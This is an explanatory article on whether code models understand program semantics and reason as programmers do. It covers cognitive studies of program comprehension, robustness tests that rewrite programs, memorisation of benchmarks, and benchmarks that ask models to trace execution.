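# What code models learn about programs, and whether they reason as programmers do

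## Code models and how programmers understand code

A code model is a neural network trained wholly or partly on source code. The term covers small networks built for a single job, such as summarising a function or flagging a bug, and the general language models that now write and repair software on a large scale. These models learned mostly from programs that people had written and shared, picking up whatever regularities helped them predict the text, without being given explicit rules of a programming language. Researchers only partly know how much code models have learned about program semantics, meaning what a program does when it runs as opposed to how its text looks.

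Researchers also ask whether the models work out what a program does the way a programmer would. Psychologists had studied programmers for years before code models existed, and their findings are the natural standard of comparison, though a less clear-cut one than it may seem.

### From text to prediction

A model receives a program as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text: a keyword, a bracket, a name or a fragment of a name. During training it takes in a stretch of code and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, the procedure tries to make this quantity small:

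L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The exponential of L is the perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers instead train some smaller code models to fill in tokens blanked out in the middle of a program. Developers of large models add further rounds of training that reward answers that pass tests or that people prefer.

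Calculating L doesn't involve running the program. Suppose a function builds up a value in a variable called `total`, and the model must predict what follows `return`. The token `total` is a good guess, and L is the same whether the model predicts it by following the calculation or only from having seen thousands of functions that end this way.

The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives a weight to every token it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1. The head then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At the `total` after `return`, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the line that last changed `total`.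 After the final layer, the model turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

People call such a network a black box because they do not understand the computation that its numbers carry out. Anyone can download a model with open weights and record every hidden state as it runs, but seeing these numbers is not enough to understand the computation. To study it, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the program from the hidden states. They can also make an intervention, changing a hidden state in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes. They can trace an output back through the network to score how much each part of the input contributed, or retrain the model and compare it with the earlier version.

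Outsiders can study a closed model only by sending it text and reading its output, which sometimes includes a few token probabilities. They can still rewrite a program and compare the model's answers, ask for the value of each variable line by line, or delete part of the input and see how the output changes. But only the company that owns the model can use probes or interventions on its internals. As a result, most of the published evidence about internals comes from small or medium-sized open models working on short programs, and outsiders know many of the strongest models only by their behaviour.

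### One small function

A single example will serve throughout. This Python function adds up the odd numbers in a list:

```python
def sum_odd(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

The expression `x % 2` gives the remainder when x is divided by 2, so the test picks out odd numbers. The function returns 8 for the list [3, 4, 5].

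Before Python can run the function, a parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree, which shows its grammatical structure. Part of the tree looks like this:

```
function sum_odd
├── assign: total = 0
├── for x in numbers
│   └── if
│       ├── test: x % 2 == 1
│       └── body: total += x
└── return total
```

The tree shows that `total += x` is inside the `if`, which is inside the loop. It does not show the data flow, which is how values move through the code. Here, values pass from `numbers` to `x`, from `x` into both the test and the addition, and from each version of `total` to the next until the last one reaches `return`. Control flow is the order in which the lines run, including the jump back to the top of the loop.

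Neither the tree nor the flow of data depends on a particular list. The execution trace does. It records the lines that run and the program states they produce, a program state being the values of all variables at one moment. For [3, 4, 5] the values that change are these:

| Moment | x | Is x odd? | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | none yet | not tested | 0 |
| After the first pass | 3 | yes | 3 |
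| After the second pass | 4 | no | 3 |
| After the third pass | 5 | yes | 8 |

Renaming `total` to `a` throughout would change the text but none of the values in the table. Researchers call this a semantics-preserving change.

### How programmers read code

*Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes Ruven Brooks's theory that programmers start with a guess about the whole program and work downwards, rather than reading one pass at a time as the table does. They make this guess as soon as they learn anything about the program's purpose, and its name is usually enough. They then form narrower hypotheses until one is specific enough to check against the code. To check it, they scan for what Brooks called beacons, visible details that tend to mark a particular operation. A pair of loops with a comparison and a swap inside them, for instance, suggests sorting. In the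 example function, the name `sum_odd` supplies the first hypothesis, and a variable that starts at 0 and grows inside a loop strongly supports it.

On this account, a reader fully understands a program after finding a purpose for every line and code to support every hypothesis. von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, list the ways this can fail: the reader finds no code to support a hypothesis, finds one piece of code that fits several hypotheses, or finds code that no hypothesis explains. Readers also do not give up a hypothesis easily. According to Tiemens, someone who sees numbers printed in ascending order will probably go on believing that the program sorts them, even after finding no sign of a sort in the code.

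Susan Wiedenbeck tested beacons by letting programmers study a program briefly and then recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others. The novices' figures are hard to interpret because they tended to remember the top of the program, and many beacons lay deep inside it. The gap among the experts is large, but recall is indirect evidence of which lines they used to understand the program.

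In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts' expectations come from two kinds of knowledge. The first is a stock of plans, which are generic program fragments that do familiar jobs. In the running total plan, for example, a program sets a variable to zero and adds to it on each pass through a loop. The second is a set of conventions, which they called rules of programming discourse. These include the rules that a variable's name should reflect its function and that a program should contain no dead code, meaning code that can never have an effect.

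Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment, which used pairs of programs, one that followed the usual plans and conventions and one that broke them. Soloway and Ehrlich removed one line and asked participants to supply the line that best completed the program, without telling them what it was for. Experts did better than novices overall, but unconventional code hurt the experts' performance more. When they made mistakes, they tended to write the line that the usual plan called for, even where the program needed a different one. If the example function began with `total = 1`, it would return 9 on [3, 4, 5], but an experienced reader in a hurry might well say 8.

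Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, tested whether plans or control flow organise a programmer's memory of a program. If plans do, `total = 0` and `total += x` should be close together in memory, because they belong to the same plan. If control flow does, a line should be closer to its neighbours in the same sequence or loop. Eighty professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, studied eight fifteen-line programs for four and a half minutes each. They then saw single lines and had to say quickly whether each had been in the program. On average, they recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster when the preceding line came from the same control-flow unit than when it came from the same plan. Among the quarter who understood the programs best, the difference was 237 milliseconds.

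The same programmers answered questions about what they had read. They made the fewest errors on individual operations (15%) and the order of execution (21%). Error rates were higher for data flow (28%), program state (30%) and what the program was meant to achieve (34%). So even professionals found it fairly hard to say what values a program would hold at a given point, which is what an execution trace records.

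The programmers understood a program's purpose later than its control flow. For a second study, Pennington brought back 40 of them, those with the highest and lowest comprehension scores, and gave them 45 minutes with a 200-line program. They again knew control flow best, and 57% of the statements in their written summaries described procedure, against 13% that described function. After they had half an hour to modify the program, they made fewer errors about purpose and data flow than about control flow. The shift was larger among those who had to think aloud while they worked, which Pennington took as a sign that the task mattered, and not just the extra time.

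The two experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily count against plans. To fill in a missing line, readers have to rely on what they expect, while a speeded memory test measures how they have stored the text after a few minutes. Experts could easily store a program by its control flow and still use plans when they have to guess. The results also varied by language, with COBOL programmers doing better on data flow and FORTRAN programmers on control flow. Pennington's participants answered without the program in front of them, whereas programmers maintaining software can usually consult the code.

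Stanley Letovsky's model is the least orderly of the four and perhaps the most realistic. For *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), Letovsky recorded professionals talking as they tried to understand a program, and found that they constantly asked questions and made conjectures. Von Mayrhauser and Vans report that Letovsky sorted the conjectures into guesses about why something is there, how the program achieves a goal, and what a given variable or function is. In Letovsky's model, readers work top down or bottom up, depending on which seems likely to teach them more at that moment. They may know that a program must do something before they have found where, and keep that question open until they find the code that does it.

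Experts who recognise a familiar plan often do not analyse the code in depth, which von Mayrhauser and Vans call shallow reasoning. Détienne showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time. They inferred a counter and a later loop from just the declaration of an integer named `I`. *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, by Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, says that when a function has no comments, understanding it depends almost entirely on the names in it. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warned that a maintainer who relies on purely local clues can misunderstand the code, especially when the parts of one plan are scattered through the program.

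### What it would mean to reason like a programmer

In 2021 Una-May O'Reilly of MIT said the grand challenge ahead was to find out whether code models "reason about code the way humans do" and, if not, how researchers could make them do so (MIT News, *Toward deep-learning models that can reason about code more like humans*). Her doctoral student Shashank Srikant built a thesis around this question. *Understanding Computer Programs* (Srikant, 2023) asks what human understanding of code rests on and whether code models share a similar basis. It tests how well models withstand small edits to a program and uses scans of programmers' brains as they read code.

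At the thesis defence, Srikant illustrated the problem with a function called `remove_extras`, which copies a list and leaves out the duplicates. A person still understands the function when its input is renamed from `lst` to `ABC`, but one summarising model misread 30% of programs after a single variable name was changed. If models were learning intrinsic properties of programs, Srikant told MIT News, "it should be hard to fool them". The summarising model dates from 2021, and its failure rate is weak evidence about the far larger systems of 2026.

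This argument is sound as a claim about semantics, since renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does. It is weaker as a claim about whether models resemble people, because people rely on names too. Someone who had never seen `sum_odd` might also be confused if it were named `count_even`. To make the comparison, researchers need to test programmers and models on the same edits and decide in what respects the two should match.

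Comparing errors is one possible way to test whether models reason as programmers do. A Java programmer may say that the Python function call `sum_odd([-3, 4])` returns 0, because in Java the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1 and the test for odd numbers fails. In Python the remainder is 1, so the function returns −3. A model that made the same mistake might have misapplied a rule, as the programmer did, or imitated Java code in its training data. The wrong answer alone would not show which.

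A model could also resemble programmers by relying on the same parts of the code. In a 2023 talk at ICSE, a software engineering conference, Michael Pradel described comparing models directly with skilled humans and warned of models that are "right for the wrong reason". In Srikant's work on beacons, experts agreed moderately about which parts of a program were beacons (a correlation of 0.5), and a predictor working from a code model's representations could pick them out (0.7). The model's representations therefore contain information about what experts find important, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that it uses those lines as an expert does.

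In the most demanding sense, a model reasons as programmers do if it goes through a similar series of internal steps. For `sum_odd` on [3, 4, 5], that might mean that the model's hidden states hold 0, then 3, 3 and 8, and that changing one of them changes the answer. But programmers switch between several procedures, so there is no single one for a model to match. For example, a programmer who recognises the running total can skip the loop, pick out 3 and 5, and add them. In *Virtual machines and program comprehension*, Tenenberg (1996) examined whether running a program in one's head is workable as programs grow.

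Matching the accuracy of a Python interpreter is different from understanding code as programmers do. The interpreter executes every step and returns the same result whatever the variables are called, without relying on expectations about how programs are usually written. A model could come close to that accuracy without resembling programmers in its errors, the information it relies on, or the steps it takes. Even experienced programmers fall short of the interpreter's accuracy. In Pennington's study, professionals with about ten years' experience each, working from memory, got 15% to 34% of questions about fifteen-line programs wrong, depending on the type of question.

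## Tests that rewrite a program and compare the answers

Researchers can test how much a code model relies on a program's wording by rewriting the program, asking the model for the program's result again, and comparing the answers. This works on closed models as well as open ones.

### Edits that should change the answer, and edits that shouldn't

A semantics-preserving change should leave the model's answer alone. In the example function, someone could rename `total` to `product`. The new name misleads a reader about what the variable holds, but the function still returns 8. Someone could also unroll the loop, which means taking one or more passes out of it and writing them separately:

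```python
def sum_odd(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers[:-1]:
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    if numbers:
        x = numbers[-1]
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

This version also returns 8. Without the line `if numbers:`, it would crash on an empty list, for which the original returns 0. It is easy to miss a case like this, so researchers usually run both versions on the same inputs and throw out a rewrite whose outputs differ.

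A rewrite that changes what the program does should change the model's answer. If `== 1` becomes `== 0`, the function adds up the even numbers and returns 4, although its name is still `sum_odd`. A model that keeps answering 8 has probably relied on the name, or on what such functions usually do. Researchers need this check as well, because a model that ignored the code and worked from the function's name would pass any test that only unrolled loops or renamed variables.

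A consistency score can cover both requirements. For N programs, each in several versions, it is

consistency = (1/N) Σₚ ∏ⱼ 1[f(pⱼ) = yⱼ]

Here pⱼ is version j of program p, yⱼ is the right answer for that version, and f gives the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a program counts only if the model gets every version right.

Two models can have the same accuracy but different consistency. Suppose that models A and B each get 70 of 100 programs right, and 70 of 100 again after someone renames the variables. Model A gets the same 70 right both times. Model B gets 40 right both times, 30 only before the renaming and 30 only after it. A's consistency is therefore 70%, and B's is 40%.

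### Early tests

The early tests used small, single-task networks. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models with Respect to Semantic-Preserving Program Transformations* (2021), Rabin and colleagues rewrote Java methods without changing what they did, then gave them to networks that predict a method's name from its body. Even slight changes often altered the prediction. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021), Srikant and colleagues searched for the most harmful edits, using an optimisation procedure to choose both where to edit a program and what to put there. The failure rate from such a search is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how well a model performs on the names programmers ordinarily choose.

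*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) tested large language models on Python code that begins with `len, print = print, len`. This line swaps the two functions, so `print(x)` now returns the length of x, and a correct continuation has to use each name in place of the other. The models preferred the ordinary usage, which was now wrong, and some families preferred it more confidently as the models got larger. Presumably this is because the larger models had learned more about how people use `len`.

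### Completing a rewritten program

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested code completion, in which a model receives the start of a program and writes the rest. They took reference solutions to short Python exercises (from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP) and to competition problems (from CodeContests). They rewrote each solution, cut both versions at the same place, and ran the completed programs on the problem's tests. The ten models tested were StarCoder, three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, and three versions of Google's PaLM 2.

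For each problem they calculated a mutation effect:

effect = |A(rewritten) − A(original)|

A is 1 if the completed program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, so an effect of 0 means the rewrite didn't change the outcome. The table gives the lowest and highest average effect among the ten models.

| Change | Exercises | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings as variable names | 12–25% | 13–29% |
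| Existing names shuffled among the variables | 15–29% | 16–25% |
| Condition negated and if-else branches swapped | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Two independent statements swapped | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| New name for a variable from its second assignment on | 5–22% | 18–34% |

Swapping two independent statements is about as harmless as an edit can be, but it still had an effect of 5–13%. Some of the effect in the other rows may therefore come from a general sensitivity to any edit. The last row's figures for the exercises come from only 22 pairs of programs.

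The if-else change preserves what the whole program does, but it changes what the model has to write, because Hooda and colleagues cut the program just after the condition. In a version of `sum_odd` with an `else` branch, the line after `if x % 2 == 1:` should be `total += x`, while the line after `if x % 2 != 1:` should leave `total` unchanged. StarCoder failed to switch the branches in a function that finds the largest sum along a path. After the condition changed from `>` to `<=`, it wrote the same two branches in the same order as before, so the function chose the smaller number at each step.

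Hooda and colleagues then compared StarCoder's errors with its training data, in which `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct completions by 16.9 percentage points, while the reverse lowered it by 1.5. Replacing `==` with `!=` lowered it by 13.2 points, and the reverse by 7.4. Replacing `<` with `>=` lowered it by 5.0 points, and the reverse did not lower it. Three pairs of operators in one model are limited evidence, but in every pair StarCoder did worse when the more common operator was replaced with the rarer one. A model that simply worked out what the condition means would probably not show this pattern.

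New names affected larger models less. On the exercises, random names had an effect of 24.6% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (weights) and 14.4% for the version with 70 billion. Size made much less difference when the condition in a competition problem changed, with effects of 29.7% and 28.6%. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code, did no better on those changed problems, at 27–33%.

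### Predicting what rewritten code returns

Asking what a function returns is a more direct test, because a model that completes a program can sometimes write its way around a part that it has misread. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave models a Python function and an input, and asked for the output with an explanation. The first version of their paper covers six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The programs came from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, with 479 contest programs, and CRUXEval, with 800 short functions. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made five changes:

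- giving a variable a random name
- mirroring a comparison, so that `x == 0` becomes `0 == x`
- negating a condition and swapping the if and else branches
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- unrolling the last pass or two of a loop

Renaming barely changed the average accuracy of most of the models. Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of the six, got 62% of the LiveCodeBench programs right both before and after the renaming, but they were not all the same programs. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska counted a program as solved if the model got the original or a renamed version right, the score rose to 82.9%. So on about a fifth of the programs, Qwen2.5-Coder failed on the original and succeeded once a variable had a meaningless name. Since its overall accuracy stayed the same, it must also have failed on renamed versions of programs it had solved before.

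The design may exaggerate this instability. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told four of the models when an answer was wrong and let them try again, for up to five rounds. If a function can only return True or False, one wrong guess reveals the answer. Each extra version of a program also gives a model another chance to be right. But the effect doesn't depend on second attempts. SemCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to explain what code does as it runs, had one attempt per version, with randomness turned off. Its score still rose from 48.0% to 71.6% when renamed versions also counted.

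In one example, SemCoder correctly predicted that a function called `minPossibleSum` would return 1 and explained why. After the set `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`, SemCoder got both the answer and the reasoning wrong.

A model can also give a right answer with flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska read the explanations that accompanied correct predictions on LiveCodeBench and judged the reasoning flawed in 13% of cases for Qwen2.5-Coder, 16% for SemCoder and 61% for Llama 3.2, the smallest model and the only one without special training on code.

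A revised version of the paper covers nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Loop unrolling was the most damaging change, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 29.0%. That is an astonishing drop for an edit that moves a pass or two out of a loop, and it sits oddly with the first version of the paper. There, unrolling cost no model more than 8 points. It was the worst change on LiveCodeBench for CodeGemma, Granite Code and Llama 3.2, but Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder lost more when the branches swapped places, and Mistral did slightly better on unrolled code. One of the strongest models available at the end of 2025 would have to be far more fragile than models with 7 billion parameters. Somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of that drop. (Researchers have also looked for the cause of the difficulty inside open models, which the section on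 interventions takes up.)

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found a smaller but still large drop for GPT-5.2. They tested 14 models on CRUXEval, 11 of them open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. One set of rewrites changed the structure of the code by swapping operands or blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, or inserting dead code. In a separate test, they replaced every identifier with a name drawn at random from popular Python projects. The new names were therefore ordinary ones that had nothing to do with the program. These are the accuracies for six of the models:

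| Model | Original code | Changed structure | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

Spiess and colleagues also changed only the inputs to a program, which could change the right answer. They used 684 of the programs, with ten new inputs for each. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6% of the new inputs, but got all of a program's inputs right for only 56.1% of programs. The two figures were 96.6% and 82.8% for GPT-5 Nano, and 99.4% and 97.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The second figure in each pair is a consistency score measured across inputs instead of across rewritten versions of a program.

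Such scores are bound to be lower than accuracy. A model that was right 96.6% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all ten answers right on about 71% of programs, so GPT-5 Nano did better than it would have if its mistakes were random. A model with GPT-5.2's accuracy and randomly scattered mistakes would get all ten right on about 10% of programs. GPT-5.2 did so on 56.1%, so its errors were concentrated in certain programs.

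GPT-5.2 scored 99% only on the original programs with the benchmark's original prompt. Its score fell to between 75% and 80% when Spiess and colleagues changed the code, the inputs or the instructions. For example, it got 76.2% of the unmodified programs right when they added instructions to keep track of types and possible errors. In a small share of the changed cases, it wrongly predicted that the program would crash. Spiess and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Nano held up better because it is a compressed model, which makes it less prone to overfitting. They ran each closed model with its default settings, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

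### Memory of the test material

CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on its programs. Memorisation could explain a near-perfect score that drops sharply as soon as anything changes. Two studies from 2026 tried to test older models for memorisation directly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, used real unit tests, which compare the result of some code with an expected value, from 14 Python repositories. They hid the expected values and asked seven models to supply them. They then used a tool driven by a language model to write new inputs for the tests and record the new correct values, without changing the repositories' own code. A model that had memorised the published tests would lose that advantage on the new ones.

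When the models had the source files that each test used, all seven did worse on the new tests. Qwen-2.5-14B fell the most, from 0.508 to 0.420 on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. GPT-4.1-Mini fell from 0.666 to 0.588, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the seven, from 0.691 to 0.650. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation.

Harder tests would have produced the same result, though, and the tool was meant to design more complex tests, including edge cases. Another of Wang and colleagues' results fits this explanation better than memorization. When they gave the models files picked by a search method, which could miss relevant ones, the gap between old and new tests shrank to 0.025 or less. If the models had memorized the published answers, the gap should have grown, because they should have relied on those answers more when they didn't have all the code.

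*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models repair old and recent bugs. The old bugs come from Defects4J, a long-established collection of bugs in Java projects that were probably in many models' training data, along with their fixes. The recent ones come from GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023. De Koning and colleagues rewrote the faulty functions in ways that people had rated as natural, for example by replacing a variable's name with a synonym or an `else if` with a nested `if`. They asked each model ten times to repair each version, and counted the attempts whose fix passed the project's tests.

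On Defects4J, all seven models did worse after the rewriting. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 4.0 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 16.0. On GitBug-Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better on the rewritten bugs. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 8.7 points there, more than on Defects4J, but this drop was measured on 15 bugs and was not statistically significant.

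The measured drops on Defects4J probably overstate the effect of rewriting somewhat. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in its ten attempts on the original. This rule includes bugs that a model fixed by luck but excludes those it could have fixed and happened to miss, so the success rate would tend to fall in a second round even if the rewriting had no effect. The problem is clearest for StarCoder2, which started at 13.9%, barely above the 10% a bug needed to be included, so its drop to 6.1% could be mostly luck. But the same rule applied to GitBug-Java, where the two strongest models did not get worse, so selection is unlikely to fully explain the drops on Defects4J.

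For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues could also use L, from the previous section, to measure how familiar the original code was. A low L means that the model predicts the text well, perhaps because the text was in its training data. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, performance dropped more on the most familiar ones, with correlations from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 to 0.40 for StarCoder2, although the StarCoder2 result was not quite significant. Three of the models also had larger drops on the least familiar bugs, which memorisation can't explain. Predictable code may also be easier to repair, which leaves more room for performance to drop. The evidence for memorisation in this study is stronger than in RepoReasoner, mainly because of the contrast between old and recent bugs, but it is still indirect.

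### From fragile answers to missing understanding

Hooda and colleagues' results show that the models' answers depended on something besides what the program does. They concluded that the models they tested lack understanding of concepts such as data flow and control flow, but the results are weaker evidence for that, because an experienced programmer might fail the same test. In Soloway and Ehrlich's study, experts' performance fell more than novices' when code broke the usual conventions. Names also affect how easily people understand code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt titled *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*.

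A programmer who meets `eAJMfVcq` may read more slowly, but with pencil and paper can still follow the set through the loop and reach the right answer. SemCoder wrote out its reasoning and still got the answer wrong. If a model has room to work step by step and still gives a different answer because of a variable's name, the fact that people also slow down doesn't excuse the error.

Rewritten code may also be unusual or harder to follow. An unrolled loop has more lines to keep track of, and dead code adds something irrelevant to rule out. De Koning and colleagues cite a finding by Le-Cong and colleagues that unnatural rewrites caused a significant portion of the changed predictions in program repair. This objection is strongest against random strings as names, although Hooda and colleagues point out that programs put through an obfuscator or a minifier contain such names. It is much weaker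 against a synonym or `<=` in place of `>`, which programmers read every day.

A test can badly underestimate a model if the prompt doesn't draw out an ability the model has. Some of the new inputs that Spiess and colleagues tried made the program crash. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which doesn't mention crashes, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of these cases. With a prompt that included an example and an instruction to consider errors, it named the right error in 80.6%. The same change raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 48.6% to 98.2%.

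The scores on rewritten code are also too high for a model that only matches surface patterns. After Spiess and colleagues replaced every name in each function with an irrelevant one, GPT-5.2 still predicted the exact output for 76% of the functions, down from 99%. It could not have taken those outputs from the names. The drop is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the model to debug, but it is compatible with a model that usually follows the code and sometimes relies on what looks familiar.

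Stronger models' scores often drop less, but there are exceptions. Renaming lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than one point and GPT-5.2's by more than 23, although the two had scored about the same before it. None of these studies includes a frontier model newer than those two, which date from late 2025, so the drops may not apply to the models of late 2026.

None of the five studies gave its rewritten programs to programmers, either. CRUXEval's functions are short enough to work through by hand, so programmers could predict the outputs of the original and rewritten versions, some under time pressure and some without a time limit. If the same edits misled both the models and the hurried programmers, the models' errors would look like those of a person skimming familiar code. It would be much harder to say that models read code as programmers do if the edits misled only the models.

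## Tests that ask a model to trace execution

A model that correctly predicts a program's output may have followed the program step by step or reached the answer some other way. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by asking the model which lines run and what values the variables hold along the way.

### Four questions about one run

The simplest question about the call `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` is what it returns. A model can get 8 by tracing the loop through its three iterations, or by inferring from the function's name that it should add 3 and 5.

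Researchers can instead give a model the output and ask for an input that produces it. If the function adds the odd numbers in a list and the output is 8, then [3, 5], [7, 1] and [3, 4, 5] are all correct, while [8] is wrong because 8 is even. *More* (2026) describes this task as abduction, which means reasoning from a result back to something that would explain it. A model can answer without following the function's loop, as long as it knows what the function does.

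Many inputs can produce the same output, so researchers need to run the function on the model's answer to grade it. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that a model with 1.8 billion parameters reproduced the benchmark's own input only 17.7% of the time, but 53.6% of its inputs gave the stated output.

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 445 pairs of questions, one forward and one backward. In each pair, the model first predicts how a program behaves on one input, then changes the input to make the program behave differently. With the example function, it might have to change [3, 4, 5] so that `total += x` runs on every pass, which it could do by replacing the 4 with a 7.

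A question about which lines run is closer to the execution itself. If it asks only whether `total += x` runs at all, a model can safely guess yes, since the line runs for any list with an odd number in it. It is harder to guess which line comes next after the test on the second pass. (Python goes back to the top of the loop, because 4 is even.)

The most detailed question is about the program state: what is `total` after the second pass? A model can get this wrong and still return 8, as two of these traces do:

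| Trace | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Adds the 4 by mistake | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Goes through the list backwards | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

A model that wrote the trace with the mistaken 4 can't have got its answer from that trace, because 7 plus 5 is 12. The backwards trace does add up, so a model might have worked out the answer that way, although Python doesn't. Someone who graded only the final answer would give all three traces full marks.

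### The benchmarks of 2024

*CRUXEval* (2024), the source of the 800 short functions that Spiess and colleagues rewrote, covers only inputs and outputs. The model Code Llama 34B was given the name of a Python library function and asked to write a new function that used it, along with five test inputs. It generated 102,000 functions this way, and *CRUXEval* kept 800. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the selection left out functions that needed heavy computation, had side effects or did arithmetic. `sum_odd` would probably have been excluded because it does arithmetic.

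In September 2024, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gave scores of about 56% on both CRUXEval tasks for a model that wrote out its steps. By the end of 2025, the best models in Spiess and colleagues' tests got about 99% of the outputs right, so CRUXEval can no longer separate the strongest models. A nearly perfect score can also overstate how well a model traces code, as GPT-5.2's results on rewritten code showed.

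Two other benchmarks from 2024, REval and CodeMind, examined execution in more detail. REval tests whether a model can tell which lines a run covers, which statement comes next, and what value a variable has after a chosen line. CodeMind's tests showed that models were fragile on programs with loops, according to the review of earlier work in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a paper from the company Intent Computing and academics at two American universities.

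### CoRE and superficial execution

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) objected that REval fills in fixed question templates and uses only one version of each program. For their own benchmark, they had seven language models each solve 1,044 programming problems, producing 7,308 programs. They discarded any program that failed a test, had too few branches, or shared too many tokens with another solution to the same problem. This left 255 programs for 60 problems, about four per problem. Because different models wrote them from scratch, they vary more than versions made by renaming a variable or unrolling a loop in an existing program.

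Gao and colleagues built a benchmark of 243 questions about program states. They recorded the programs' execution traces, showed them to five models, and told each model to ask about the step where a reader was most likely to go wrong. One sample question was about the value of an array element on the second pass of a loop. Human experts checked the results.

CoRE has two main measures. For output consistency, a problem counts only if the model predicts the right output for every version of the program on every test input, which takes about 33 correct predictions. The other measure is the share of state questions that the model answers correctly. Gao and colleagues then multiply the two for each problem and take the average over N problems:

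combined score = (1/N) Σₚ Iₚ × Wₚ

Iₚ is 1 if all the outputs for problem p are right and 0 otherwise, and Wₚ is the share of state questions about p that the model answers correctly.

Eight models from 2025 were asked first to answer directly and then to reason step by step. The table shows both measures as percentages.

| Model | Outputs, direct | States, direct | Outputs, with steps | States, with steps |
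|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 51.7 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 62.9 | 34.1 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 18.9 |

GPT-5 got every output right for 85% of the problems, but with the direct prompt it answered only 19% of the state questions correctly. Gao and colleagues call this superficial execution, meaning a model gives correct outputs without correctly working out the states in between. GPT-5's combined score was 15.9% with the direct prompt and 55.8% with written steps.

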